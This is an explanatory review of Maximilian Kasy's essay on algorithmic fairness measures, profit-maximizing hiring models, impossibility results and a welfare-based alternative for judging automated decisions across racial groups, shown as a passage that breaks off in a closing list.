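# Maximilian Kasy's critical review of algorithmic bias and racial inequality

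## The essay, its hiring model and the fairness measures it reviews

*Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (2024) is an essay by Maximilian Kasy, a professor of economics at the University of Oxford, on how to judge automated decisions that treat racial groups differently. Employers, banks, courts, universities and health providers base decisions about people on algorithmic predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay. These systems often select a smaller share of one racial group than of another. Computer scientists have proposed many formal definitions of when such a gap is unfair. Kasy reviews them and rejects most as moral standards.

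Kasy argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness measure how far a decision departs from the decision-maker's own goal, usually profit, and so encode that goal instead of the interests of disadvantaged groups. He wants researchers to study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare, both between racial groups and within them. He calls the first approach the fairness paradigm, under which differences in merit can justify unequal treatment, and the second the welfare paradigm, under which decisions are judged by how well people fare as a result.

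The University of Oxford lists Kasy's research interests as the social foundations of statistics and machine learning, economic inequality, job guarantees and basic income. Kasy (2023) first released the essay in June 2023 as a working paper of Oxford's economics department. The IZA Institute of Labor Economics in Bonn issued a revised version as a discussion paper in April 2024, and the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy* published the final version later that year. In the 2023 abstract, Kasy wrote that the contradictions between fairness definitions and profit motives vanish when profits are "approximately maximized"; the 2024 versions omit "approximately".

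The essay appeared in a journal issue on caste, class and race. The issue's editors, the economists William Darity and Isabel Ruiz, favour stratification economics, which traces gaps between social groups to differences in power and inherited advantage rather than to supposed defects of the groups themselves. In their introduction, *Caste, class, race, and inequality* (2024), they place Kasy's essay among the papers on labour markets and discrimination law in Europe. They take from it that an algorithm can be fair by certain criteria and still preserve or worsen inequality, unless its designers explicitly consider the welfare of marginalized groups. Darity and Ruiz add that hiring tools and judicial risk assessments could reinforce existing biases if nobody monitors them. Kasy's argument concerns what happens even when an algorithm has no bias in the usual sense, so it does not depend on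 this more familiar worry.

### Two invented cases

Kasy opens with two hypothetical scenarios. In the first, a company uses an algorithm to predict which employees will add most to its profits, so that it can promote them. The algorithm passes over several Black employees, whom Kasy names Lakisha and Jamal, while their White colleagues Emily and Greg are promoted. An audit finds that this happened because the algorithm predicted from historical data that Lakisha was more likely than her colleagues to have children, and that Jamal was more likely to be caring for elderly relatives. Either might limit their availability outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the system does not discriminate, because it maximizes profit as intended.

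In the second case, a university uses an automated system to admit undergraduates. The system predicts each applicant's university grades from high school grades, standardized tests and demographic information. The university has historically had few minority students, and the system partly corrects for this by setting different predicted-grade cutoffs for different demographic groups. John, a White applicant, is rejected and complains. An auditor concludes that the algorithm is biased because it did not treat applicants with the same predicted grades equally.

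Kasy asks whether these verdicts match our moral intuitions, and he clearly thinks they do not. The economist checks the promotions against profit, the auditor checks the admissions against predicted grades, and each finds fault only where a decision departs from the organization's presumed goal. The economist therefore accepts the rule that holds Black employees back because of likely care duties, and the auditor faults the rule that admits more minority students. Neither considers the income and status that come with a promotion, or the job prospects that come with a degree. Kasy calls it an "ideological sleight of hand" to replace the interests of disadvantaged groups with profit and still speak of fairness.

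The second case is less clear-cut than the first because the auditor assumes that the university cares only about grades. If the university also wants a representative student body, the separate cutoffs serve its goal, and the charge of bias fails even on the auditor's own terms. The verdict therefore depends heavily on which goal one assigns to the decision-maker, and Kasy's formal model makes that choice explicit.

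### The hiring model

The model has one employer choosing among candidates for a job. For each candidate, the employer makes a decision D, which equals 1 for a hire and 0 for a rejection. Every hire costs the same wage, w, and brings in M, the candidate's contribution to profit before the wage. Kasy calls M merit or productivity, but it does not measure moral desert. For example, when he applies the model to preventive medicine, M is a patient's probability of developing a chronic illness.

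An employer who could see M would hire everyone whose M exceeds w. Usually the employer sees only a set of features X, such as schooling, work history and test scores. One of these features is A, which equals 1 if the candidate belongs to some group of interest, such as a racial minority, and 0 otherwise. A hiring algorithm is a function d(X) = P(D = 1 ∣ X), the chance that a candidate with features X gets the job. In this literature, claims that an algorithm is fair or biased are usually claims about d.

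Expected profit is E[D(M − w)]: the average, over all candidates, of M − w for each hire and zero for each rejection. The employer has nothing but X to go on, so the decision can follow merit only as far as X reveals it. Write m(X) = E[M ∣ X] for the average merit of candidates with features X. Expected profit then becomes

E[d(X) · (m(X) − w)].

Each set of features X adds its own term to this average, and the employer can set each term separately. Hiring candidates with features X raises profit if their expected merit m(X) is above the wage w and lowers it if m(X) is below w, so the employer maximizes profit by hiring when expected merit exceeds the wage.

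To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose the wage is £40,000 a year. Candidates with one set of features bring in £45,000 on average, and candidates with another set bring in £38,000. Each hire of the first kind adds an expected £5,000 to profit, and each hire of the second kind loses an expected £2,000, even though some candidates of the second kind would have been excellent. If an employer hires some of the second kind while turning away some of the first, swapping one for the other would raise expected profit by £7,000. Central to tests for algorithmic bias, in Kasy's account, is the observation that an employer who could make a profitable swap is not maximizing profit.

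The model assumes that the employer knows m(X), but a real employer has to estimate it from past data. The model can also describe other decisions. For a bank, D is approving a loan and M is the probability of repayment; for a university, D is admission and M is the later grade average. In Kasy's bail example, D is release and M is the probability of further police encounters. A judge wants M to be low, so the rule has to be reversed to release people with a low m(X).

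### Taste-based and statistical discrimination

Economists distinguish two reasons why an employer might treat groups differently, and the model separates them. One is taste-based discrimination, a concept Gary Becker introduced in 1957, in which an employer treats a group worse even though this lowers the employer's own profit. In the model, the features X consist of group membership A and all other features, Z. Suppose two kinds of candidate have the same Z but belong to different groups, and the first kind has higher expected merit. An employer who rejects some of the first kind while hiring some of the second could raise profit by swapping them. Since group membership is the only feature that differs between the candidates, the employer is giving up profit to satisfy a preference about groups.

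Statistical discrimination means using group membership because it helps to predict merit, and it does not reduce the employer's profit. If A carries information about M that Z does not, then m(X) depends on A, and an employer who follows the profit-maximizing rule will hold candidates with identical CVs to different effective standards. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, give the example of an employer who sees each applicant's sex and a test score between 0 and 100, and sets separate passing scores for men and women. If the passing score is lower for men, some men are hired with scores that would have disqualified a woman. Patty and Penn point out that this outcome is no less harmful when the employer has no animus toward women.

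Theorists disagree about where the correlation between A and M comes from. In models that follow Edmund Phelps, the groups differ in qualifications for outside reasons, such as past discrimination or unequal incomes. In models that follow Kenneth Arrow, the groups start out identical, but people's beliefs about one another lead them to behave differently. Kasy points out that nearly all hiring based on this correlation counts as fair under the fairness paradigm, because an employer who uses A to predict M is maximizing profit. The exception is an employer whose beliefs about a group are false. The law is stricter in the United States, where, as Patty and Penn note, hiring on the basis of gender is illegal disparate treatment even when gender is correlated with skill.

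### The fairness measures

The table lists the fairness measures Kasy reviews and the idea from economics he pairs with each, where he names one. Predictive parity and equal error rates use merit directly, while conditional statistical parity and the causal measure use chosen features X′ instead.

| Measure | Requirement | Formula | Counterpart in economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity | Average merit is the same across groups among the people selected | E[M ∣ D = 1, A = 1] = E[M ∣ D = 1, A = 0] | Hit rate test |
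| Equal error rates | Among people of the same merit, the chance of selection is the same across groups | E[D ∣ M = m, A = 1] = E[D ∣ M = m, A = 0], for m = 0 and m = 1 | None named |
| Conditional statistical parity | Among people with the same chosen features X′, the chance of selection is the same across groups | E[D ∣ A = 1, X′ = x′] = E[D ∣ A = 0, X′ = x′] | Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition |
| Causal fairness | Changing only the group a person appears to belong to leaves the chance of selection unchanged | E[D(1, X′) ∣ X′ = x′] = E[D(0, X′) ∣ X′ = x′] | Audit studies |
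| Individual fairness | Similar people have similar chances, whatever their groups | E[D ∣ X = x₁] ≈ E[D ∣ X = x₂] when x₁ and x₂ are close | Horizontal equity |
| Demographic parity | The share of people selected is the same across groups, whatever their merit | E[D ∣ A = 1] = E[D ∣ A = 0] | None named |
| US 80% rule | The disadvantaged group's selection rate is at least 80% of the other group's | E[D ∣ A = 1] / E[D ∣ A = 0] ≥ 0.8 | None named |

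Kasy's 2024 essay uses "balance for the positive class" as another term for predictive parity, but Kasy and Abebe (2021) use it for equal error rates in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Kasy and Abebe also write the decision as W and its cost as c, while the essay uses D and w.

A small example shows how the measures differ. Suppose merit is either 1 (productive) or 0 (unproductive), and 100 people apply from each of two groups. In the first group 50 are productive, and the employer hires 40 of them along with 10 unproductive applicants. In the second group 25 are productive, and the employer hires 20 of them along with 5 unproductive applicants. Predictive parity holds, since 80% of the hires in each group are productive. Productive applicants also have an 80% chance of being hired in either group. But unproductive applicants have a 20% chance in the first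 group and about a 7% chance in the second, so only one of the two error rates is equal across groups. Demographic parity fails because the employer hires 50% of applicants from the first group and 25% from the second.

Predictive parity has a companion condition for rejections, which requires average merit among people with D = 0 to be the same across groups. The example violates it, since 20% of the rejected applicants in the first group are productive, compared with about 7% in the second. The economic counterpart of predictive parity, the hit rate test, comes from John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd's 2001 study of highway searches. In that study, D is the decision to search a car and M is whether the car contains drugs. If searches of White drivers turn up drugs more often than searches of Black drivers, the police are apparently searching Black drivers on weaker grounds. The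 same comparison applies to hiring, but the harm is reversed because selection is a benefit. A group whose hires are better on average has probably faced a higher bar. Kasy derives the test from the profit-maximizing rule under what he calls a strong assumption, that the decision-maker observes only people's group.

The definition of equal error rates swaps D and M. The condition for productive people (M = 1) is often called "equality of opportunity", and the two conditions together "equalized odds". In statistical terms, the chance of selecting someone with M = 1 is the power of a test, and the chance of selecting someone with M = 0 is its size.

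An auditor often cannot observe M, so conditional statistical parity compares people who share certain features X′, which stand in for merit. The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which labour economists have used since the 1970s, follows the same logic. It divides a gap between groups, such as a wage gap, into a part associated with differences in measured characteristics and a part those characteristics leave unexplained. The dispute is always over which features belong in X′. The company that passed over Lakisha and Jamal may well satisfy the condition if evening availability counts as a legitimate feature, but the same promotions may look discriminatory if it doesn't.

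These measures are all statistical comparisons between groups. A causal measure would require that group membership have no effect on the decision. Nobody can assign people a race by experiment, and some scholars doubt that the effect of race is well defined. But researchers can change the race that an employer perceives. In an audit study, they send out job applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the applicant's name. In the table, D(a, x′) is the decision on an application with features x′ that signals group a. Kasy dates this literature from a 2004 experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, but the method is older. The names in his promotion scenario come from the title of their paper. Darity and Ruiz link the first British tests to the Race Relations Act of 1968, and report that one early study found Asian immigrants at the greatest disadvantage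 and no discrimination against Australians.

Individual fairness is defined without reference to groups. It requires that similar people have similar chances, which economists call horizontal equity, so someone must decide which differences between people count. It does not limit how differently an algorithm may treat people who are not alike.

Unlike the other measures, demographic parity and the 80% rule compare selection rates without reference to merit or any substitute for it. Demographic parity is based on the difference between the two rates, and the 80% rule on their ratio. Equal rates satisfy both, but the two measures can give different impressions of a shortfall. For example, selection rates of 4% and 2% are only two percentage points apart, but their ratio is 0.5, the same as for 50% and 25%. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 has long served as a sign of disparate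 impact, meaning a practice that falls more heavily on one group, whether or not anyone intended it. An employer can defend such a practice as a business necessity, which reintroduces something like merit.

The legal standing of the 80% rule has weakened since Kasy wrote. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) applies. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretations, including these guidelines, rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department objected that employers could face liability for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent, and that this pressured them to discriminate by race. By October the White House was reviewing the EEOC's proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's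 *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the official timetable projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The EEOC has said that its withdrawal would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

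## Whether fairness measures only protect the decision-maker's goal

Kasy's claim that most fairness measures encode the decision-maker's goal rests on a short argument:

1. A decision-maker has a goal, and merit M is what each person contributes to it.
2. A decision-maker who could get closer to the goal by selecting more people from one group and fewer from another is treating the first group worse than the goal requires.
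3. Fairness measures object to unequal treatment only where differences in merit do not account for it, and in those cases such a swap is available.
4. A decision-maker who pursues the goal perfectly therefore satisfies the measures, however unequal the outcome.

Kasy infers that the measures formalize the interests of the employer or the bank. Those interests may coincide with a disadvantaged group's, but the measures don't guarantee that they do.

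### Deriving the hit rate test from profit

The hit rate test, which compares the average merit of the people selected from each group, is the simplest illustration. Suppose an employer knows only each candidate's group. Everyone in group a then has the same expected merit, m(a), which is also the average merit of the people hired from that group. If m(1) is greater than m(0), the employer loses money by rejecting anyone from group 1 while hiring anyone from group 0. An employer who hires some but not all candidates from each group can therefore avoid the loss only if m(1) = m(0), in which case the hiring passes the test.

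The derivation needs the condition "some but not all". If both groups' expected merit exceeds the wage, the employer hires everyone, and the averages can differ without any discrimination.

In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, first circulated in 1999, Knowles, Persico and Todd derived the test from a richer model in which drivers respond to the police. If searches of one group turned up drugs more often, police would search that group more, fewer of its members would carry drugs, and its hit rate would fall until the groups' rates were equal. Because of this adjustment, the test remains valid in their model even when researchers see only part of what the police see. Maryland police were more likely to search Black drivers than White drivers, but Knowles and colleagues found the disparity consistent with unprejudiced police maximizing drug finds. Kasy objects to this kind of verdict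 because it clears the police by reference to their own goal and leaves out the burden on innocent drivers.

### Measures that do not follow from profit

Kasy exempts demographic parity and the 80% rule from his criticism because neither refers to merit. An employer who could see merit and hired exactly the productive candidates would satisfy predictive parity and equal error rates. But if half of the first group and a quarter of the second were productive, the hiring rates would be 50% and 25%, which would fail both demographic parity and the 80% rule. The employer could achieve demographic parity by also hiring enough unproductive candidates from the second group to raise its rate to 50%. Error rates would then be unequal, because unproductive candidates would have a better chance of being hired in the second group than in the first. Kasy mentions affirmative action to compensate for historical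 injustice as one reason an employer might do this.

A decision-maker can sometimes equalize selection rates without getting worse results. In *Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Cannot Be Justified by Efficiency*, Feigenberg and Miller compared highway patrol troopers in Texas and found that those who searched more often were no less likely to find contraband in a given search. They concluded that troopers could search all racial groups at the same rate without changing the total number of searches or finding contraband less often.

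The exception should probably be wider than Kasy makes it. An employer who uses group membership to predict merit is maximizing profit, but fails an audit study because changing the name on an application changes the decision. Some profit-maximizing statistical discrimination is therefore unfair by the causal measure in Kasy's own list.

### When merit means medical need

In medicine, M can stand for something patients themselves care about, such as their need for care. If a health provider allocates extra care by need, then treating patients with the same need equally protects them, and so does a fairness measure based on M.

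In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues studied a case in which this protection failed. American health systems use a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and primary care appointments. The algorithm predicts each patient's future medical costs as a proxy for need. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later costs averaged $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

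At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients. This was because Black patients received less care, and so generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated replacing White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

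This procedure is the profitable-swap argument with health in place of profit. It shows that a merit-based comparison can serve the people subject to a decision if M measures something they need. Kasy classifies the case as mismeasured merit, which assumes that the provider's real goal was health. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that the programme aimed at least partly to reduce costs. For a provider that cared only about costs, the algorithm would have measured merit correctly, and predictive parity based on cost would not have revealed a problem. Much of Kasy's objection is therefore better directed at who chooses M than at the mathematical form of the measures.

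### The impossibility result

Another objection is that results show fairness measures conflict with one another. If they all measured only departures from profit maximization, an employer could satisfy them all at once by maximizing profit.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the conflict from a formula that links the measures. Let p be the share of a group that is productive, v the share of its hires who are productive, t the chance that a productive member is hired and f the chance that an unproductive member is hired. Productive hires make up p · t of the group and unproductive hires (1 − p) · f, and v fixes the ratio between them. Hence

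f = p/(1 − p) · (1 − v)/v · t.

Under predictive parity, the share of hires who are productive (v) is the same in both groups. If the share of productive applicants who are hired (t) is also the same, but the share of applicants who are productive (p) differs, then the share of unproductive applicants who are hired (f) must differ too, unless v is 1 and nobody unproductive is hired.

Chouldechova applied the formula to COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had correctly reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be rated high risk as White defendants who did not. The company behind COMPAS replied, also correctly, that the score satisfied predictive parity. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended. At those rates, a score that satisfied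 predictive parity and flagged the same share of reoffenders in each group would also flag Black defendants who did not reoffend about 1.6 times as often as White defendants who did not.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They required a given score to correspond to the same probability in each group, and people with the same true outcome to receive the same average score whatever their group. Both conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same share of positive cases. They also showed that both conditions can hold approximately only if one of these situations approximately holds.

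The later paper *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) explores the exception for equal shares. In its model, people can change their behaviour in response to the rule, as drivers do in the model of Knowles and colleagues. An institution can then adjust rewards or penalties so that the groups behave alike, which removes the conflict. But the same decision may then carry a heavier penalty, or a smaller benefit, for one group than for the other.

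### Kasy's reply and its proof

Kasy relies on the exception for perfect prediction. He rejects the conclusion that fairness is impossible, comparing it to the claim that Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting shows democracy is impossible. In his view, predictive parity and equal error rates are imperfect approximations of profit maximization, and the conflict between them fades as profit approaches its maximum. His Proposition 2 states this formally for the case where merit is 0 or 1 and the wage w is between 0 and 1.

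The proposition uses regret, R, the profit lost compared with an employer who could see everyone's merit. Rejecting a productive candidate loses 1 − w, and hiring an unproductive one loses w, so

R = P(M = 1, D = 0) · (1 − w) + P(M = 0, D = 1) · w.

For people of merit m, the gap between the two groups' chances of being hired is then at most

(R / min(w, 1 − w)) · (1/s₁ + 1/s₀),

where s₁ is the share of all candidates who belong to group 1 and have merit m, and s₀ is the corresponding share for group 0. A matching bound limits the gap in average merit among those hired, with s₁ and s₀ now counting the hires from each group as shares of all candidates. Another does the same for those rejected.

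The proof has three steps. First, every mistake adds a loss of at least the smaller of w and 1 − w, so the overall probability of a mistake is at most R / min(w, 1 − w). Second, the error rate in any subgroup, such as productive members of group 1, is at most this overall probability divided by the subgroup's share of all candidates, a limit it reaches if all the mistakes fall in that subgroup. Third, the difference between two error rates cannot exceed their sum, which gives the bound. So if an employer makes almost no mistakes, its error rates cannot differ much between groups.

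### What the theorem needs

The following example, which is not Kasy's, shows how much depends on making almost no mistakes. Two groups are the same size, and the wage is 0.5. Applicants look either strong or weak. In both groups, those who look strong have an 80% chance of being productive, and those who look weak have a 20% chance. Half of group 0 and a quarter of group 1 look strong, and the employer hires only the applicants who look strong, and all of them.

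No other hiring rule would earn the employer more from this information, since 0.8 is above the wage and 0.2 is below it. Predictive parity holds, because 80% of the hires in each group are productive. But of every 100 people in group 0, 50 are productive and the employer hires 40 of them, or 80%. Of every 100 in group 1, 35 are productive and the employer hires 20 of them, or 57%. Regret is 0.1, because the employer makes a mistake about one applicant in five and each mistake costs 0.5. The theorem's bound on the gap in hiring rates between productive people in the two groups is about 1.94, which rules out nothing because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

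The table repeats the calculation with more informative appearances.

| Productive among strong-looking / weak-looking | Productive people hired, group 0 | Productive people hired, group 1 | Gap | Regret | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 80% | 57% | 0.23 | 0.1 | 1.94 |
| 90% / 10% | 90% | 75% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.07 |
| 95% / 5% | 95% | 86% | 0.09 | 0.025 | 0.56 |
| 99% / 1% | 99% | 97% | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.12 |

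In every row, the employer maximizes profit and the hiring rates are 50% and 25%. Only the quality of prediction changes. Proposition 2 therefore requires near-perfect prediction as well as profit maximization. The claim in the essay's abstract that the contradictions vanish when profits are maximized is true only if the maximum means the profit of an employer who can see merit directly.

Kasy is more careful in his conclusion, where he says that a profit-maximizing firm "able to predict well" will come close to satisfying most standard fairness measures. In 2021, Kasy and Abebe explicitly listed perfect predictability as an assumption and warned that without it, profit and predictive parity may diverge. Actual predictions can be far from perfect. In the COMPAS data that Kasy and Abebe analysed, 64% of Black and 60% of White defendants with scores above 4 reoffended within two years.

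When prediction is imperfect, equal error rates can require decisions that maximizing profit does not. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) found that the best compromises between a decision-maker's goal and group fairness generally apply different cutoffs to different groups. They also restate the usual fairness measures as averages of how well people fare under the decisions made about them. For example, giving productive people equal chances of being hired means that productive people in every group benefit equally, on average, from hiring decisions. Predictive parity is much harder to interpret this way, because their restatement requires a person's benefit to equal their merit whether or not the employer hires them. Kasy's objection is therefore stronger against predictive parity than against equal error rates.

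Even so, a measure that costs the employer money need not help the disadvantaged group. Suppose the employer in the first row of the table had to hire productive people from both groups at the same rate. Of every 100 applicants from group 0, 50 look strong, and the cheapest way to comply would be to reject about 14 of those 50 and hire nobody extra from group 1.

### An optimal rule that fails the hit rate test

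Predictive parity holds in the example above because a strong appearance means the same thing in both groups, but it fails in Kasy's car-search example. There, a search is worthwhile if the chance of finding drugs exceeds w = 0.5, and half of the drivers in each group carry drugs. Police see one clue, which half of the drivers in each group display. Everyone who displays the clue in group 1 is carrying drugs, compared with three quarters of those who display it in group 0.

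Police do best by searching exactly the drivers who display the clue. Among drivers who don't display it, the chance of finding drugs is zero in group 1 and 25% in group 0. The hit rates are then 100% in group 1 and 75% in group 0, and an auditor who sees only groups and search results would conclude that police are discriminating against group 0. But police can't improve on these searches, because they already search everyone in group 1 who displays the clue.

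Kasy and Abebe attribute the failure to the difference between average and marginal merit. Taste-based discrimination concerns the people who barely qualify for selection, but a hit rate averages over everyone selected, including people far above the threshold. Anwar and Fang (2005), in *An Alternative Test of Racial Prejudice in Motor Vehicle Searches*, treat this "infra-marginality" as a well-known weakness of such tests. In the model of Knowles and colleagues, drivers certain to be searched would stop carrying drugs and the gap would close, but Kasy's example holds behaviour fixed. He presents infra-marginality as a problem for auditors with incomplete information, but it also counts against his broader argument, because a decision-maker can pursue the goal as well as the available information allows and still violate predictive parity.

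### Mismeasured merit, selection and small samples

Kasy lists several reasons why real decisions might fall short of maximum profit and so violate the measures. One is that M is often hard to observe, as in the hospital case or when police records stand in for criminal behaviour. If police stop one group more readily, an algorithm trained on their records will rate its members as riskier. The error may stay hidden because the algorithm can predict the recorded outcome accurately.

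Selection bias arises because decision-makers usually learn M only for the people they select. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. This is not a problem if the algorithm's designer has every feature that influenced the earlier decisions. But suppose loan officers approved applicants with short credit histories only after a reassuring interview, and nobody recorded the interviews. Past borrowers with short histories would then have repaid more often than such applicants in general would, and an algorithm trained on their loans would overestimate how likely new applicants with short histories are to repay. Kasy points to work on bail decisions by David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull that offers a way to correct for this bias.

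An employer must also estimate m(X) from a limited number of past cases. Writing m̂(X) for the estimate, the expected squared error in predicting M is

Var(M ∣ X) + Var(m̂(X)) + (E[m̂(X)] − m(X))².

The second term is how much the estimate varies from one sample to another, and the third is its systematic error. Machine learning methods trade one against the other, and more data usually reduces both. The first term is the variation in merit among people who look identical to the employer, and more data on the same features cannot reduce it. In the example with strong-looking and weak-looking applicants, it causes all of the regret. Kasy includes this term in his formula but does not discuss it as a reason the measures fail, although it is the one that applies even to an employer with unlimited data.

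### Three senses of "bias"

Kasy warns that writers on algorithms switch between three meanings of "bias". In statistics, a biased prediction is systematically too high or too low for people with given features. In the economics of discrimination, bias is a departure from profit maximization. In moral argument, it is unequal treatment without justification. The hospital algorithm predicted costs with little statistical bias, and it had no economic bias for a provider interested only in costs, but neither fact justifies passing over sicker Black patients.

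Kasy's essay treats minimizing prediction errors as equivalent to minimizing regret, which is correct when both can fall to zero but not in general. Take a candidate with a 40% chance of being productive and a wage of 0.3. Hiring the candidate adds 0.1 to expected profit, so an employer who maximizes profit will do it. An algorithm designed to minimize errors will reject the same candidate, because hiring would be a mistake 60% of the time.

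## Judging algorithms by their effect on welfare

The welfare paradigm compares selection rules by how well people fare under each. A hospital or an employer can predict its chosen measure of merit accurately and still leave people worse off. Kasy takes the approach from welfare economics and programme evaluation, the field that estimates a policy's effects on the people it reaches.

### Whose welfare counts, and how much

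An evaluator first has to decide whose welfare counts. Kasy lists citizens, everyone living in a territory, all living people, future generations and animals as possibilities, but does not choose among them. His formulas cover only job applicants, so they leave out, for example, an applicant's children and the firm's customers.

The evaluator then needs Y, a numerical measure of each person's welfare. The narrowest measure counts only a person's legal rights. Broader measures count resources such as education, income and health, or the options a person really has. Under utilitarianism, the most common view in welfare economics, Y measures how people's lives actually turn out, judged by their own preferences. The choice of measure can change the evaluation of a decision. For example, a promotion that gave Lakisha a higher salary but required evening work she could not combine with caring for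 children might raise her welfare measured by income but lower it measured by her own preferences.

The last step is to combine everyone's Y into a single figure for social welfare. One common form is E[v(Y)], the average of Y after rescaling by a function v. If v is concave, each extra unit of Y adds less than the one before, so a small gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. For example, if v is the square root of income in thousands of pounds, raising one person's income from £16,000 to £25,000 increases their v(Y) by 1. Raising another's from £36,000 to £49,000 has the same effect, although the rise is £4,000 larger. Kasy adds that a social welfare function might also include the principle that race, gender or parental status should not determine how well a person fares.

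### The welfare formula

Each person has two potential outcomes: Y¹, their welfare if selected, and Y⁰, their welfare if not. Only one of them ever happens:

Y = D · Y¹ + (1 − D) · Y⁰.

Nobody can observe the effect of selection on one person, Y¹ − Y⁰, but averages are easier. If an algorithm bases its decisions only on X, then among people with the same X, nothing but chance separates those it selects from those it rejects. The two sets of people are therefore comparable, and each shows what would have happened, on average, to the other. Social welfare under a rule d(X) is then

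Σₓ [E[v(Y) ∣ D = 1, X = x] · d(x) + E[v(Y) ∣ D = 0, X = x] · (1 − d(x))] · P(X = x).

Kasy's manuscript prints D = 1 in both terms. The second should be D = 0, because it describes rejected people.

Like expected profit, this is a sum with a separate term for each set of features. Hiring raises social welfare when a job improves people's lives, but the applicants who would benefit most may not have the highest expected merit. Suppose a job pays £36,000 and the employer can hire half the applicants, of whom half would otherwise earn £16,000 and half £25,000. Using the square root of earnings in thousands of pounds, average welfare is 5.5 if the employer hires the poorer half and 5 if it hires the better-off half. But the employer will hire the better-off applicants if they have higher expected merit. An evaluator who also cares about profit can use a weighted average of welfare and profit,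 an idea Kasy credits to an anonymous reviewer.

To estimate the effect of a new rule in practice, an evaluator would:

1. collect data on people whom an algorithm selected or rejected on the basis of recorded features X, including how they fared afterwards;
2. use a flexible regression to estimate average v(Y) for each combination of D and X;
3. weight the two estimates for each person by the chances of selection and rejection under the new rule;
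4. average the results over everyone and compare them with the results for other rules.

Doing the last step separately by race shows how a rule would change the gap between groups. The same method can estimate the whole distribution of welfare, which matters because a rule can narrow the average gap between groups while widening gaps within them.

### Why equal selection rates are not enough

Kasy uses the equation Y = D − A to show that equal treatment can leave welfare unequal. Y is a person's welfare, D is 1 if they are hired and 0 if not, and A is their group, 0 or 1. Being hired adds 1 to anyone's welfare, but members of group 1 start 1 below members of group 0. If the employer hires half of each group, demographic parity holds, but average welfare is 0.5 in group 0 and −0.5 in group 1.

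Kasy concludes that equal welfare would require a higher selection rate for group 1. In this example, the two rates would have to differ by 100 percentage points, so the employer would have to hire everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. If group 1 started only 0.2 behind, a difference of 20 percentage points would be enough. Making up for a large disadvantage that arose elsewhere therefore requires a large gap in selection rates, and a policymaker who adopts the welfare paradigm might prefer to act on the disadvantage directly.

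The example also shows how much depends on v. Every hire adds the same amount to total welfare, so an evaluator who simply adds up Y has no reason to favour either group. The case for hiring more people from group 1 comes entirely from giving more weight to people who are worse off.

### Limits of the method

Kasy concedes in a footnote that the method fails for deterministic rules, which always make the same decision about people with the same features. The profit-maximizing rule in his own model is deterministic. If the wage is £40,000, every candidate with an expected merit of £45,000 gets the job, so there are no rejected candidates with that expected merit from whom an evaluator could estimate how those hired would have fared without the job. The evaluator could compare people just above and just below the cutoff, but this would estimate the job's effect only for borderline candidates.

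Making the decisions partly random would solve this problem and may have other benefits. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) compared lending rules on a German credit dataset. They measured fairness by the gap in welfare between groups, and rules with a random element produced smaller gaps than strict cutoffs for the same benefit to the lender.

Another difficulty is that the evaluator has to know how rejected people fared. A bank, for example, is unlikely to know what happened to the incomes of applicants it turned down, so the evaluator would usually need outside records, such as tax data.

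The method also assumes that selecting one person does not affect anyone else's welfare, which is rarely true when the number of jobs is fixed. If an employer has 50 openings, the evaluator can easily correct part of this by comparing only rules that fill 50. But a rejected applicant's welfare also depends on which jobs are left elsewhere. Suppose an employer begins to hire more Black applicants, and the White applicants it now rejects take jobs at other firms that would otherwise have gone to Black workers. An evaluation of the first employer alone would overstate how much its new rule reduced racial inequality. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, similarly argue that earlier work on welfare and fairness, including Kasy's paper with Abebe, neglects the wider economics of scarce resources and the choices people make, such as whether to apply.

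### Racial inequality without biased predictions

Kasy suggests that biased predictions may not be a central cause of racial inequality, to the extent that firms maximize profit and predict well. He calls the importance of biased predictions an empirical question, and the evidence doesn't settle it. Lang and Kahn-Lang Spitzer (2020), in *Race Discrimination*, found substantial evidence that discrimination exists but little knowledge of how much of the gap between racial groups it explains. Firms also often predict poorly, which weakens the premise that they predict well.

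Kasy's more important point is that accurate algorithms can also create or widen racial gaps. He lists several ways this can happen:

- **Statistical discrimination:** The resulting inequality can sustain itself if workers who expect employers to pass them over have less reason to train.
- **Merit shaped by past disadvantage:** An algorithm may correctly predict that an applicant will be less productive, when the reason is that earlier employers or schools denied that person opportunities.
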